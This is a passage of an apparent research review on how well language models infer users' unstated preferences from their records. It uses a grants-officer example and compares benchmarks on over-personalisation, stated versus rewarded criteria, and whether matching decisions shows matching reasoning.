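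The system applies the rules and records how often the user accepts the result. If accuracy falls unusually far below its running average, the system can ask another question and propose a change to the rules. It adopts the change only if the new rules would have done at least as well as the old ones on the decisions the user has already judged. When Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers, the system rejected 25 of the 33 changes it proposed.

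The main tests used three sets of household tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing a user who had a fixed list of preferences. Averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time on the three sets. Models given no information about the user chose it 50%, 28% and 31% of the time, and the better version of CIPHER chose it 73%, 44% and 58% of the time.

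Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested 30 people on kitchen tasks. CLIPR was right 84% of the time on tasks like the sample requests, compared with 70% for a system that kept the raw conversation instead of writing rules, and 61% for CIPHER. On less familiar tasks, the scores were 87%, 85% and 81%, so writing rules made little difference there. Nearly all the participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, but because of choice blindness, their agreement is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

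This approach suits preferences that people know they have but didn't mention, like the traveller's dislike of long layovers. It is less certain to find the officer's preference for clear writing. A model might notice that the applications differ in clarity and ask her about it, but she could sincerely answer that she judges only need and track record.

### Inferring a preference and acting on it

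When a model gets someone's preferences wrong, it may have failed to infer the preference, or it may have inferred it correctly but failed to act on it. *Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, introduces the Preference-based Planning benchmark to distinguish these failures. The benchmark covers 290 preferences about chores in simulated homes. A model receives three examples of a user's past behavior and a vague instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", and has to plan the steps the way that user would want, which might include washing the apple first.

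The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, which received the examples as text logs. The error is the number of steps someone would have to add, remove or change to correct the plan.

| How the model planned | Preferences about objects and places | Preferences about the order of chores |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the examples | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| After stating the preference it inferred | 2.41 | 12.48 |
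| After receiving the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |
| (Average length of the correct plan) | 15.80 | 35.87 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models fail mostly because they don't infer the preference correctly. This is clearly true for objects and places, where the plans were almost perfect once the model had the right preference, but only partly true for the order of chores, where nearly half of the error remained.

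The improvement between the first two rows also suggests a simpler problem, which is that the models may not have looked for preferences because the prompt for planning directly didn't mention them. A prompt that told the models to infer the preference silently also reduced the error substantially, so developers can fix part of the problem by adding that instruction.

Models inferred preferences less accurately from video than from text. From text, GPT-5.5 correctly named 92% of the preferences about objects and places and 78% of those about order. From video, Gemini 3.1 Pro named 63% and 52%. Gemini's accuracy also depended more on the setting. For preferences about order, it fell from 68% when the test took place in the same room as the examples to 52% when the test took place elsewhere, while GPT-5.5's fell from 87% to 78%.

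### Finding the relevant part of the record

Xu and colleagues gave the models the relevant examples, but a real assistant has to find them. The officer might want every figure in a memo to her trustees and no figures in a letter to an applicant. A model that had seen both documents would need to work out which one to follow when writing the next.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find and apply unstated preferences, using 756 histories of conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. In one, a researcher wants a paper to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr Chen and computational methods when writing with Dr Park. The user never states these preferences directly, but reveals them by criticising the assistant's drafts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated most of the material, and people checked that the conversations expressed the preferences.

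After eight conversations, a model receives a new request and has to state the preference that applies to it. Precision is the share of the model's answer that matches the true preference, and recall is the share of the true preference that the answer covers. Kim and colleagues tested ten models:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- GPT-4o and o3-mini
- Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking
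- DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral 7B

No model exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 49% precision and 65% recall, so about half of what it attributed to the user was wrong or irrelevant.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received only the relevant conversations, its precision rose to 70% and its recall to 85%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding those conversations. As in the simulated homes, applying a known preference was easier than finding it. The model's replies to the new requests scored 7.2 out of 10 when it had to find the preference in the full history, 8.6 when it had only the relevant conversations, and 9.6 when it received the preference itself.

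Kim and colleagues also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 used a preference from the wrong context in 86% of those answers. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 40%, and in another 50% it made no real use of the history and inferred something obvious from the new request. More reasoning about the past can therefore change the kind of mistake a model makes without reducing the number of mistakes, although DeepSeek-R1 scored higher overall.

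A small experiment in *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Gemma-3-4B answered 26% of four-option questions correctly with no information about the user, 29% with five preferences of mixed relevance, and 63% with five relevant ones. A larger collection of old emails might hardly help the officer's assistant unless the assistant can tell which emails are relevant.

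### Falling back on stereotypes

A model that can't find the evidence, or doesn't look for it, can still do very well by guessing what most people would want. Without any examples of the user's behaviour, GPT-5.5 named 82% of the preferences about objects and places in the simulated homes, only ten percentage points fewer than with examples. Without examples, it named just 19% of the preferences about order, so naming those correctly is much better evidence that it has learned something about the user.

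*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how models respond when someone doesn't fit the usual pattern. The researchers had GPT-5 invent 1,000 users and conversations in which the users reveal their preferences by accident. For example, someone might ask for help polishing an email that mentions where they like to eat. A model later has to choose the most suitable of four replies, or write its own.

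The tests used six OpenAI models: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. On average, they were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a stereotype of the user, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. Digital twins similarly rely too heavily on demographics.

An assistant that guesses typical preferences works worst for people with unusual ones, who most need it to learn from their records. If most grants officers like impact statistics but one officer ignores them, the assistant may keep adding statistics to her drafts. An average score across users could hide this problem, because the assistant will do well with typical people.

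The length of the histories doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. When Jiang and colleagues cut the conversations to a quarter of their length by removing irrelevant material, accuracy did not improve significantly. Training helped more. Qwen3-4B, a small model they rewarded for correct answers to similar questions, reached 54% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 46% for GPT-5-Chat. It reached 55% when it kept a short running summary of each user instead of rereading the whole history. However, GPT-5 generated both the training and test questions, so the small model may partly have learned what kinds of people GPT-5 invents.

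### Missing a change of mind

The officer's preferences may also change. In the rejection letters, "invite the applicant to try again" scored −1, −1 and +2. If the third letter is the newest, she may have started inviting applicants to try again only recently, and PREDICT would drop the preference because the two older letters contradict it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues assume that people's preferences are consistent within a reasonable period, and Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences are stable for as long as the system is in use.

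The evidence is mixed on whether models notice when a person's preferences change. The OpenAI models in Jiang and colleagues' test averaged 40% for preferences that stayed the same and 35% for those that changed, but the second figure varied so much that the difference may not be meaningful. In CUPID, most models did better when the user's preference had changed. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 48% when the preference had changed and 42% when it had not.

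Kim and colleagues think this happened because models give more weight to recent conversations. When a preference had changed, the conversations that expressed the new one came late in the history. Favouring recent evidence is sensible, but a model can do it without recognising that a preference has changed. If the officer's last three letters went to old friends, such a model might make every later letter too familiar. A better test would include histories in which the latest evidence is the exception.

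### Mistaking whose preference it is

People's records contain many wishes that aren't their own. The officer's inbox contains requests from applicants and instructions from trustees, and she may ask an assistant to improve a letter that a colleague wrote. None of this is direct evidence of what she likes.

In Jiang and colleagues' test, models averaged 42.1% on questions about the user's own preferences, but only 17.5% on questions where they had to distinguish someone else's preferences from the user's. Random guessing among four replies would score 25%, so the models seem to have tended to choose replies that suited the wrong person. Results varied widely between models, so some must have scored considerably higher than the average.

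The foundation could reduce the problem by labelling who wrote each document before giving it to a model. The labels wouldn't help with documents she wrote for someone else. If she drafts a speech for the chair of the trustees, the style may be entirely the chair's.

### Newer models and real people

Most of these tests ran models from 2025 or earlier on invented people. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models, including several released in late 2026, on 42 real people. The participants kept a log of their meals, work, shopping and other activities for four to six weeks. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the models had to predict those answers.

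| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (average of 54 models) | 34.8% |
| Full log (average of 54 models) | 47.2% |
| Full log (best model) | 55.0% |
| Full log, profile and a vague summary of the person's survey answers (best model, GPT-6 Astra) | 73.2% |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.0% with the most information. The summary came from the same survey answers that the models had to predict, so these figures of 70% and above don't measure how well a model can infer preferences from behaviour. The fairer figure for that is 55.0%, but it may also be too high, because about half of the events in each log were synthetic and the researchers had designed some of them to reflect the person's survey answers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the synthetic events, the scores of four models that had only the log fell by between 2 and 11 points.

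Zhang and colleagues treat 100% as the highest achievable score because the participants supplied the correct answers themselves. But participants probably wouldn't give all the same answers if asked again, so the models may be closer to the real maximum than they appear.

Newer models usually scored higher. With the most information, GPT-5 scored 58.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 62.6%, but Claude Opus fell from 64.5% for version 4.5 to 59.9% for version 4.8. A foundation that upgraded its assistant would need to retest whether it still identified and applied the officer's preferences correctly.

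Models from 2026 also have trouble with evidence that nobody mentions. For *CUE-Mem*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) created 20 simulated users whose photographs and voice messages contain background clues, such as pet supplies at the edge of a selfie or a cat miaowing during a call. Software turned the pictures and sounds into text descriptions for the models. When the users stated or clearly showed the relevant facts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 77% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4-mini answered 72%. When the facts appeared only in the background, both scored about 38%.

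People who read text versions of the same histories scored 83% in both cases, so the text contained usable clues. Some of the models' difficulty came from descriptions that left out clues, since more detailed descriptions preserved more of them. But the added detail also gave the models much more text to process, and it helped more on some tasks than others.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when someone wanted help. They used 254 moments from the logs of 15 people, who had wanted help in 111 of them. Among ten Qwen, Gemma and GPT-5 models, the best F1 score from text was 70.5%, only moderately better than the 61% a program would score by offering help every time. When models gave a reason for offering help, it matched the person's own reason at most 40% of the time.

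### Applying a preference where it does not belong

An assistant can also learn a preference correctly but apply it too widely, which researchers call over-personalisation. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) separates three things a model needs to do: know whether a preference belongs in the current reply, decide whether to apply it, and write a reply that follows the decision.

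The study used 690 tasks from two existing benchmarks, BenchPreS and RPEval. The tasks included 3,557 preferences, each labelled according to whether it should affect the reply. The models were Ministral-3-8B, Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B.

When Jang and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B only to decide which preferences applied in the BenchPreS tasks, it rejected 99% of those that didn't. But it used those same preferences when they asked it only to write the reply. GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each reply reflected the unwanted preferences, and Gemma's replies averaged 9.44. The other three models scored between 9.04 and 9.51.

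Jang and colleagues then looked for where this went wrong. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity before the models began writing. The classifiers could still identify which preferences belonged, so the models hadn't lost the information.

Next, they asked each model to state its decisions and then write the reply. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set, the model followed a wrong decision more often than it ignored a correct one. The decisions also became worse. Ministral-3-8B correctly rejected 84% of the unwanted BenchPreS preferences when it only had to decide, but 19% when it also had to write.

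There are two possible explanations. The models might have become worse at telling the preferences apart, or they might have become more inclined to apply all of them. To find out, Jang and colleagues calculated a score for each preference:

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

The score is the natural log of P(apply)/P(suppress), the ratio of the probabilities the model gives to applying and suppressing a preference, so a score above zero means the model leans towards applying it. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, telling the model it would have to write a reply raised the average score by 3.03, which multiplies the odds of applying a preference by about 20. Telling it that it would have to write the fixed phrase "Task completed." raised the score by only 0.11.

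The scores rose for both suitable and unsuitable preferences, and almost always separated the two about as well as before. The prospect of writing a personalised reply therefore made the models more likely to apply any preference, but no worse at distinguishing which ones were suitable.

This explanation suggests subtracting the average increase from each score before the model decides. In a test on new cases, this correction raised Ministral-3-8B's correct rejections on BenchPreS from 15% to 71%. A simpler method is to have the model decide in one request, then include its decisions in the prompt for a second request, where it writes the reply. The table shows how strongly unwanted preferences appeared in the replies, first when the model only wrote and then when it had decided in a separate request.

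| Model | BenchPreS, preferences listed | RPEval, preferences listed | RPEval, preferences implied in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 9.33 → 2.71 | 8.05 → 4.47 | 6.93 → 5.98 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 9.04 → 3.32 | 8.21 → 4.97 | 7.31 → 6.22 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 → 1.84 | 8.87 → 4.83 | 6.21 → 5.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.44 → 1.06 | 8.30 → 5.23 | 6.77 → 4.93 |

Separate decisions helped in every case, but least when the user had only implied the preferences, which is the case that matters most for learning from records. The benefit was smaller there partly because the models had used implied preferences less strongly to begin with. Even so, scores of 5 or 6 out of 10 mean that much unwanted material remained.

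Reasoning before writing did not solve the problem. Gemma-4-31B scored 9.57 on BenchPreS with reasoning, slightly worse than without it. However, Jang and colleagues tested only fairly small models, so it remains unknown from their study whether the strongest models of 2026 have the same bias.

An assistant can also avoid over-personalising by ignoring preferences it should use. When Gemma-4-31B decided and wrote in a single request, its score for unwanted BenchPreS preferences fell from 9.44 to 1.83, but it correctly applied only 64% of the suitable ones, down from 88% when it only had to decide. The foundation would therefore need to measure both kinds of error. Testing the assistant only on messages to the officer's colleagues could show that it had learned to include jokes, but not whether it would leave them out of a message to the hospice.

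## Whether people's stated criteria match what they reward

An assistant that applies preferences only where they are relevant may still weight them wrongly. Many products let people describe what they want on a settings page, usually in broad terms such as "accurate" or "concise", and pass the description to the model. This works only if the description matches what the person rewards.

### Over-fitting to stated criteria

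Suppose the foundation correctly tells a language model that the grants officer judges applications on need and track record. Because the model has only these two criteria to explain all her decisions, it may over-fit to them, giving them more weight than she does and giving none to clear writing, which she also rewards but never mentioned.

Her captured policy was:

her score = 10 + 8 × need + 5 × track record + 3 × clarity

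A model that shares out the weight on clarity between the other two cues might use:

model's score = 10 + 10 × need + 6 × track record

Both formulas give 58 to an application rated 3 on everything, so the model would look accurate on ordinary cases. With the usual threshold of 70, it goes wrong on these two:

| Application | Need | Track record | Clarity | Her score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
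| Urgent but badly written | 5 | 3 | 1 | 68 (reject) | 78 (fund) |
| Less urgent but well written | 4 | 3 | 5 | 72 (fund) | 68 (reject) |

If she read the model's explanations, she might not notice the problem, because they would cite the reasons she gave.

Earlier findings make both parts of the mistake plausible. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, models were more likely to apply every listed preference when they had to write a personalised reply. Spangher and colleagues found that choosing by written criteria loses some of what people like but haven't put into words. Neither study compared the weight a model gives each criterion with the weight given by the person who stated it, so they don't show how large the mistake usually is.

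If she would not endorse her own taste for good prose, she might want clarity to be ignored. She would still want the right balance between need and track record.

### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have long compared the weights people report, typically by dividing 100 points among the cues, with the weights estimated by policy capturing. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971 and found that people tend to overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the cues they rely on most. For example, someone whose estimated weights on four cues are 60, 30, 10 and 0 might report 35, 30, 20 and 15. A model that used the reported weights would give 15 points to a cue that makes no difference to the person's judgments.

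Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain a judgment using a theory about what would plausibly lead to it, rather than a memory of how they made it. These explanations are accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and usually wrong otherwise.

In one experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had a free choice moved towards the opinion in the essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion, apparently unaware that they had changed their minds.

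This theory would explain why the officer names need but not good prose. Need is an obvious and respectable reason to fund a charity, so she would probably name it even if she had no insight into her decisions. Good prose is a less obvious and slightly embarrassing reason. But the theory may be too pessimistic. Critics who reanalysed one of Nisbett's experiments found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

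People also seem to know more about the weights they give to cues than they can report as numbers. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), participants picked out their own weights from among other participants' far more often than chance. But recognition is an easier test, because someone could pass it by remembering which cues they had ignored, without knowing how much the others mattered.

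In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the policies researchers had estimated from their decisions. So if the officer doesn't recognise her captured weights, this is only weak evidence that they are wrong. The foundation could show her several sets of weights, including her colleagues', and ask which is hers. If it showed her only one set, she might accept it even if it wasn't hers, as people do in choice blindness experiments.

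### What 1,396 people said and what they rewarded

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) allowed a much larger comparison. In late 2023, its researchers surveyed 1,500 people about what they wanted from AI, then had them talk to language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these answers, which 1,396 people had rated. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100. The averages were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for being factual and informative, 87 for fluency, 81 for safety, 76 for covering different viewpoints, 70 for creativity and 54 for reflecting the participant's own values.

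Chen and colleagues measured each of these qualities in the answers with a simple program, which they call a text proxy. For example, the proxy for being factual and informative counts numbers and capitalised words, and the proxy for safety counts phrases such as "be careful". They also measured five features that the survey hadn't asked about. Their regression compared answers to the same message from the same person, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen.

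The table gives the change in rating that went with an increase of one standard deviation in a feature.

| Feature | What the survey asked about | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Nothing | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and reminders that the speaker is an AI | Nothing | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Nothing | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
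| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

Together, the five unlisted features explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies. A model using only who wrote each answer and where it appeared explained 19.5% of the variation. Adding the proxies raised this to 22.6%, while adding the unlisted features instead raised it to 23.1%.

Length was important even though the models were told to keep their answers under 50 words. But people who reward length may still be rewarding a quality they named. Participants also rated their preferred answer on each of the seven qualities, and they perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. For five of the seven, the feature most closely associated with the perceived quality was one the survey hadn't asked about. In the lens model's terms, people may use length as a cue that an answer is informative. Someone who wants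 informative answers and picks long ones may know their own criteria but misjudge which answers meet them.

### The match depends on how researchers measure it

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people gave more weight to the qualities they called important. They let each person's weight on a quality vary with that person's priorities:

weight = β_k + γ_k × S_ik

β_k is the usual weight on quality k. S_ik is how far person i put that quality above or below their other priorities, and γ_k is the extra weight that goes with each standard deviation of S_ik. If people reward what they say matters, γ_k should be positive.

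With the text proxies, γ_k averaged 0.09, which is not statistically different from zero. The proxies may have been poor measures, since cautionary phrases, for example, had almost no connection with how safe people thought an answer was. Chen and colleagues therefore tried using other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer, and γ_k averaged 0.93. People who gave safety a high priority tended to favour models that others considered safe. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average fell to −0.06, so the match was specific to the quality people had named.

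This is good evidence that people's stated priorities are related to what they reward, but the effect is less than one point on a 100-point scale. The second measure also had an advantage, because averaging many people's perceptions removes much of the noise. That measure describes the model that wrote an answer rather than the answer itself, and models that did well on one quality usually did well on the others. When Chen and colleagues removed what the qualities had in common, the average was still positive, at 0.29.

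### Concrete requests

After each conversation, participants could comment on it in their own words. Based on an automated search of the comments, 7% of people had asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% had asked for longer ones.

These requests matched people's ratings. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The researchers estimated that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length about six points less weight than someone who made no such requests, enough to cancel the usual preference for longer answers. The association was weaker but still significant when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

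An independent reader checked the program on a sample of comments. About three-quarters of the requests the program found were real, but it missed around four-fifths of all requests, mostly indirect ones such as asking for more examples. The size of the association is therefore less certain than its existence. People had also seen some answers before they commented, so the result may not apply to a question on a settings page. The result suggests that asking the officer "should applications be shorter?" may be more useful than asking "how important is clarity?", particularly after she has read a few.

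### Whether any of this improves predictions

Chen and colleagues also tested whether personal information could predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. They started with a pooled model, which got 65.8% of held-out pairs right.

| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add priorities, matched to text proxies | −0.23 |
| Add priorities, matched to perceived qualities | +0.02 |
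| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add weights estimated from the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add the person's comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Adding the best personal information, which came from comments, corrected about 13 predictions in every 10,000, while better modelling of people in general corrected 111. The gain from comments is also uncertain, because it was one of 12 comparisons and the researchers did not adjust for testing that many. Personal weights slightly improved predictions of how high a rating would be, but not of which answer would win.

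The loss from adding stated priorities is consistent with over-fitting to stated criteria but doesn't test for it directly. The statistical model learned from other participants how much to adjust for someone's priorities, rather than being instructed to follow them. Its losses could come from ordinary over-fitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

### The same people two years later

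For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the original participants back in 2025, and 530 took part. When shown the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Nearly half of the participants edited their descriptions, usually only slightly. Their stated criteria were therefore fairly stable, although this doesn't show that the criteria were accurate.

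Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic version of Llama, Meta's open model. The second was the same model with further training on everyone's 2023 ratings. The third had similar training but also learned a short code for each person from that person's ratings. The fourth had no further training, but its prompt included the person's demographics, either alone or with a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's self-description, conversations and ratings.

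| Model | How often people preferred its first answer | Average rating after the conversation, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Information about the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everyone's preferences, and the rest came from the personal code. A model given information about the person was less popular than one given none.

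The last result may reflect answer length rather than over-fitting to stated criteria. The prompted models' first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the trained ones, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of someone choosing an answer by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, people were no longer significantly less likely to choose the prompted models. The model with a personal code still had an advantage over the generic one, so it had probably learned more than to write longer answers.

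In another part of the study, GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographics and what they had written about themselves in 2023. After reading a person's four conversations, it correctly picked their favourite model 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the favourite in people's own ratings matched the favourite in their rankings 69% of the time.

Yet GPT-4o rewarded long answers about as much as the participants did. This suggests a limit to over-fitting, because a language model that knows someone's stated criteria may still reward features that most people like but seldom mention. Rewarding those common features would not help it match a person's unusual tastes.

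### Readers who described their taste

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 readers about their reading habits and what they valued in a text, such as rich characters or an original style. Each reader then saw 100 pairs of short extracts from stories, novels and poems, and chose one from each pair. Readers who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

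A small language model trained separately for each person on 90 of their choices predicted their other ten with 75.8% accuracy. A model trained on majority choices predicted the same ten with 67.7% accuracy. No method that used the survey answers exceeded about 63%, even when it also had examples of people's choices. Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have asked the wrong questions, that 60 people may be too few to learn how answers relate to choices, or that the answers may contradict the choices.

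Watching people probably has less of an advantage over asking them than these figures suggest. The researchers tested each personal model on its ten test pairs after each of ten rounds of training and reported the best score. Guessing at random on ten pairs, ten times, and keeping the best score would average about 74%. Successive rounds of training produce similar models, so the reported scores should be inflated by less than this, but the inflation could still be large. The 67.7% is less affected because each of those tests used about 200 pairs.

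Two methods give a fairer comparison because their results were not selected from their best round. A simple regression on each person's choices was about 62% accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini was 61% accurate with either a person's survey answers and demographics or a profile based on 90 choices, and giving it both didn't help. For these readers, survey answers and observed choices may have been about equally informative, though neither was very informative.

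### Asking, watching or both

If people reward things they don't mention mainly because they lack self-knowledge, the foundation should watch the officer's decisions and treat her account as a list of cues to test. Her reasons could be wrong even though she always gives the same ones. In Chen and colleagues' data, the reasons people gave were far more consistent across conversations than the estimates of what they rewarded. The older studies partly support the idea that people lack self-knowledge, but that can't easily explain why stated priorities matched ratings once the researchers measured qualities as people perceived them.

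That result suggests poor measurement, in which case the foundation should do both. If an analyst measures need by local poverty rates, but the officer uses "need" to mean that an applicant has nowhere else to turn, the officer will seem to care less about need than she says. The foundation could ask her to rate some past applications for need, track record and clarity, then use those ratings to estimate how much weight she gives each criterion. She would have to rate the applications before being reminded of her decisions, or she might adjust the ratings to fit.

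People's criteria may also depend on the context. Participants gave length more weight when they discussed controversial topics, and for most features their weights varied at least as much between conversations as between people. Neither a single list of priorities nor a single set of weights can describe this variation. The foundation would do better to ask the officer about particular situations, such as a small emergency grant, and to check her answers against her decisions in those situations.

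Finally, the researchers may have had too few observations of each person, typically six conversations. Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in how much people valued length, but when they estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. They got nearly the same result when they simulated people with lasting differences of that size. So six conversations are too few to learn a person's criteria, and the tiny gains in prediction don't show that those criteria are unimportant.

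The officer's 200 decisions about one type of task should reveal more, though a yes or no gives less information than a rating. A new officer with ten decisions would be in much the same position as the PRISM participants. For her, the foundation should start with a model of grants officers in general and adjust it using specific requests.

Measurement problems and short records seem to explain more of Chen and colleagues' results than poor self-knowledge does, so there is a good case for asking people about their preferences as well as inferring them from records. Participants in PRISM-X also found asking more acceptable, giving methods that rely on their explicit judgments an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences without asking. The foundation could turn each of the officer's answers into a specific rule, such as preferring budgets that fit on one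 page, and keep the rule only if it improves predictions of unseen decisions. It would then need a separate set of unseen decisions to measure the finished model's accuracy.

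## Whether agreeing on decisions shows the same reasoning

Suppose the foundation's finished model agrees with the grants officer on nearly all the decisions it hadn't seen. That is a good decision match. A reasoning match also requires that whatever affects her decisions affects the model's in the same direction and by about as much. The difference matters if the foundation wants to use the model on applications unlike those in her files, or to give rejected applicants an honest reason.

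### How two policies can agree and then part

The foundation could rescale the three cues so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then estimate a new set of cue weights for the officer and another for the model.

| | Need | Track record | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Researchers often compare two sets of weights, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

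cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

The similarity is 1 when the two sets are proportional, 0 when they have nothing in common and −1 when they are exact opposites. Here the top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.76 and the bottom is about 1.02, so the similarity is 0.75.

If the three cues were uncorrelated, 0.75 would also be the correlation between the officer's scores and the model's. But established charities tend to write well. If track record and clarity correlate at 0.9, and need is unrelated to either, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.97. If the cues also follow a normal distribution and the officer and the model each fund their top 30%, they will agree on about 93% of applications. The foundation could easily mistake the 7% on which they disagree for the officer's ordinary inconsistency, since she disagreed with her own earlier decisions on 15%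 of applications in the retest example.

Now suppose the foundation opens a fund that attracts many new charities, and track record is no longer correlated with clarity. If the officer and the model kept the same weights as before and each still funded 30% of applications, they would agree on 80% of all decisions. If the best writers were mostly new charities, and the correlation was −0.9, the officer and the model would agree on 71%, compared with 70% for a model that rejected every application.

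A single application can show the difference between the officer and the model. A new charity has average need, a track record one standard deviation below average and writing two standard deviations above average. The officer scores it 1.0 and the model scores it −0.6. On the old applications, her cut-off was about 0.6 and the model's was about 0.5, so she would fund the charity and the model would not.

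### Better answers with less similar weights

This can happen with real models too. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models choose the better of two responses to the same request, for about 50,000 pairs. The models also compared the responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate how much each quality influenced each model's choices.

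They then tried to make four of the models agree more with a set of reference choices made by people, AI systems or benchmark designers. One method was to add a rubric of six criteria to the prompt. The rubric raised Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the reference choices from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the weights that best predicted those choices fell from 0.59 to 0.54. Both figures rose in the other three models, so a model that matches decisions better often matches the reasoning better too, but not always.

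Another of their results echoes Dawes's finding that accuracy can depend little on having the right weights. The researchers kept Qwen3.5-4B's comparisons of the separate qualities and combined them using new weights fitted to the reference choices. Agreement was 68.6% with the six most important qualities and 69.5% with all 87, although the similarity between the two sets of weights was only 0.57.

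*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether models that share a human buying habit do so for the same reasons as people. People are more likely to buy the expensive version of a product when they think of it as a treat than when they are replacing something they have run out of. The paper tested the theory that this happens because people buying a treat care more about quality and less about price. All 12 models also chose the expensive version more often when the prompt presented it as a treat.

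The researchers then varied prices and descriptions to measure how strongly each affected the choices of ten of the models. The model became both more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. If each sensitivity had moved up or down at random, about 25% would have shown both changes. The models still responded sensibly to price and quality, so their choices were not simply erratic. But the account of human reasoning comes from earlier research and a theory, not from people answering the same questions, so this is better evidence about how the models choose than about how far they differ from people.

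### Comparing models with a court

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) applies cosine similarity to the records of two institutions. Its method builds on the lens model and compares an institution's past decisions with a language model's.

The first record was 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no features about matters such as delays and access to a lawyer. Ten language models then decided the same cases. Weller and Barkett compared the court's weights on these features with each model's, using the same type of regression to estimate both.

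The similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Four of the ten models were close to zero or below it. A model's price and its results on general benchmarks did not predict how well it would do. (GPT-5.4-mini may have had a small advantage, because it had coded the cases.)

Weller and Barkett then told the models which features had mattered to the court, describing each as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. The table gives the similarity before and after for five models.

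| Model | Without guidance | After learning the court's weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 |
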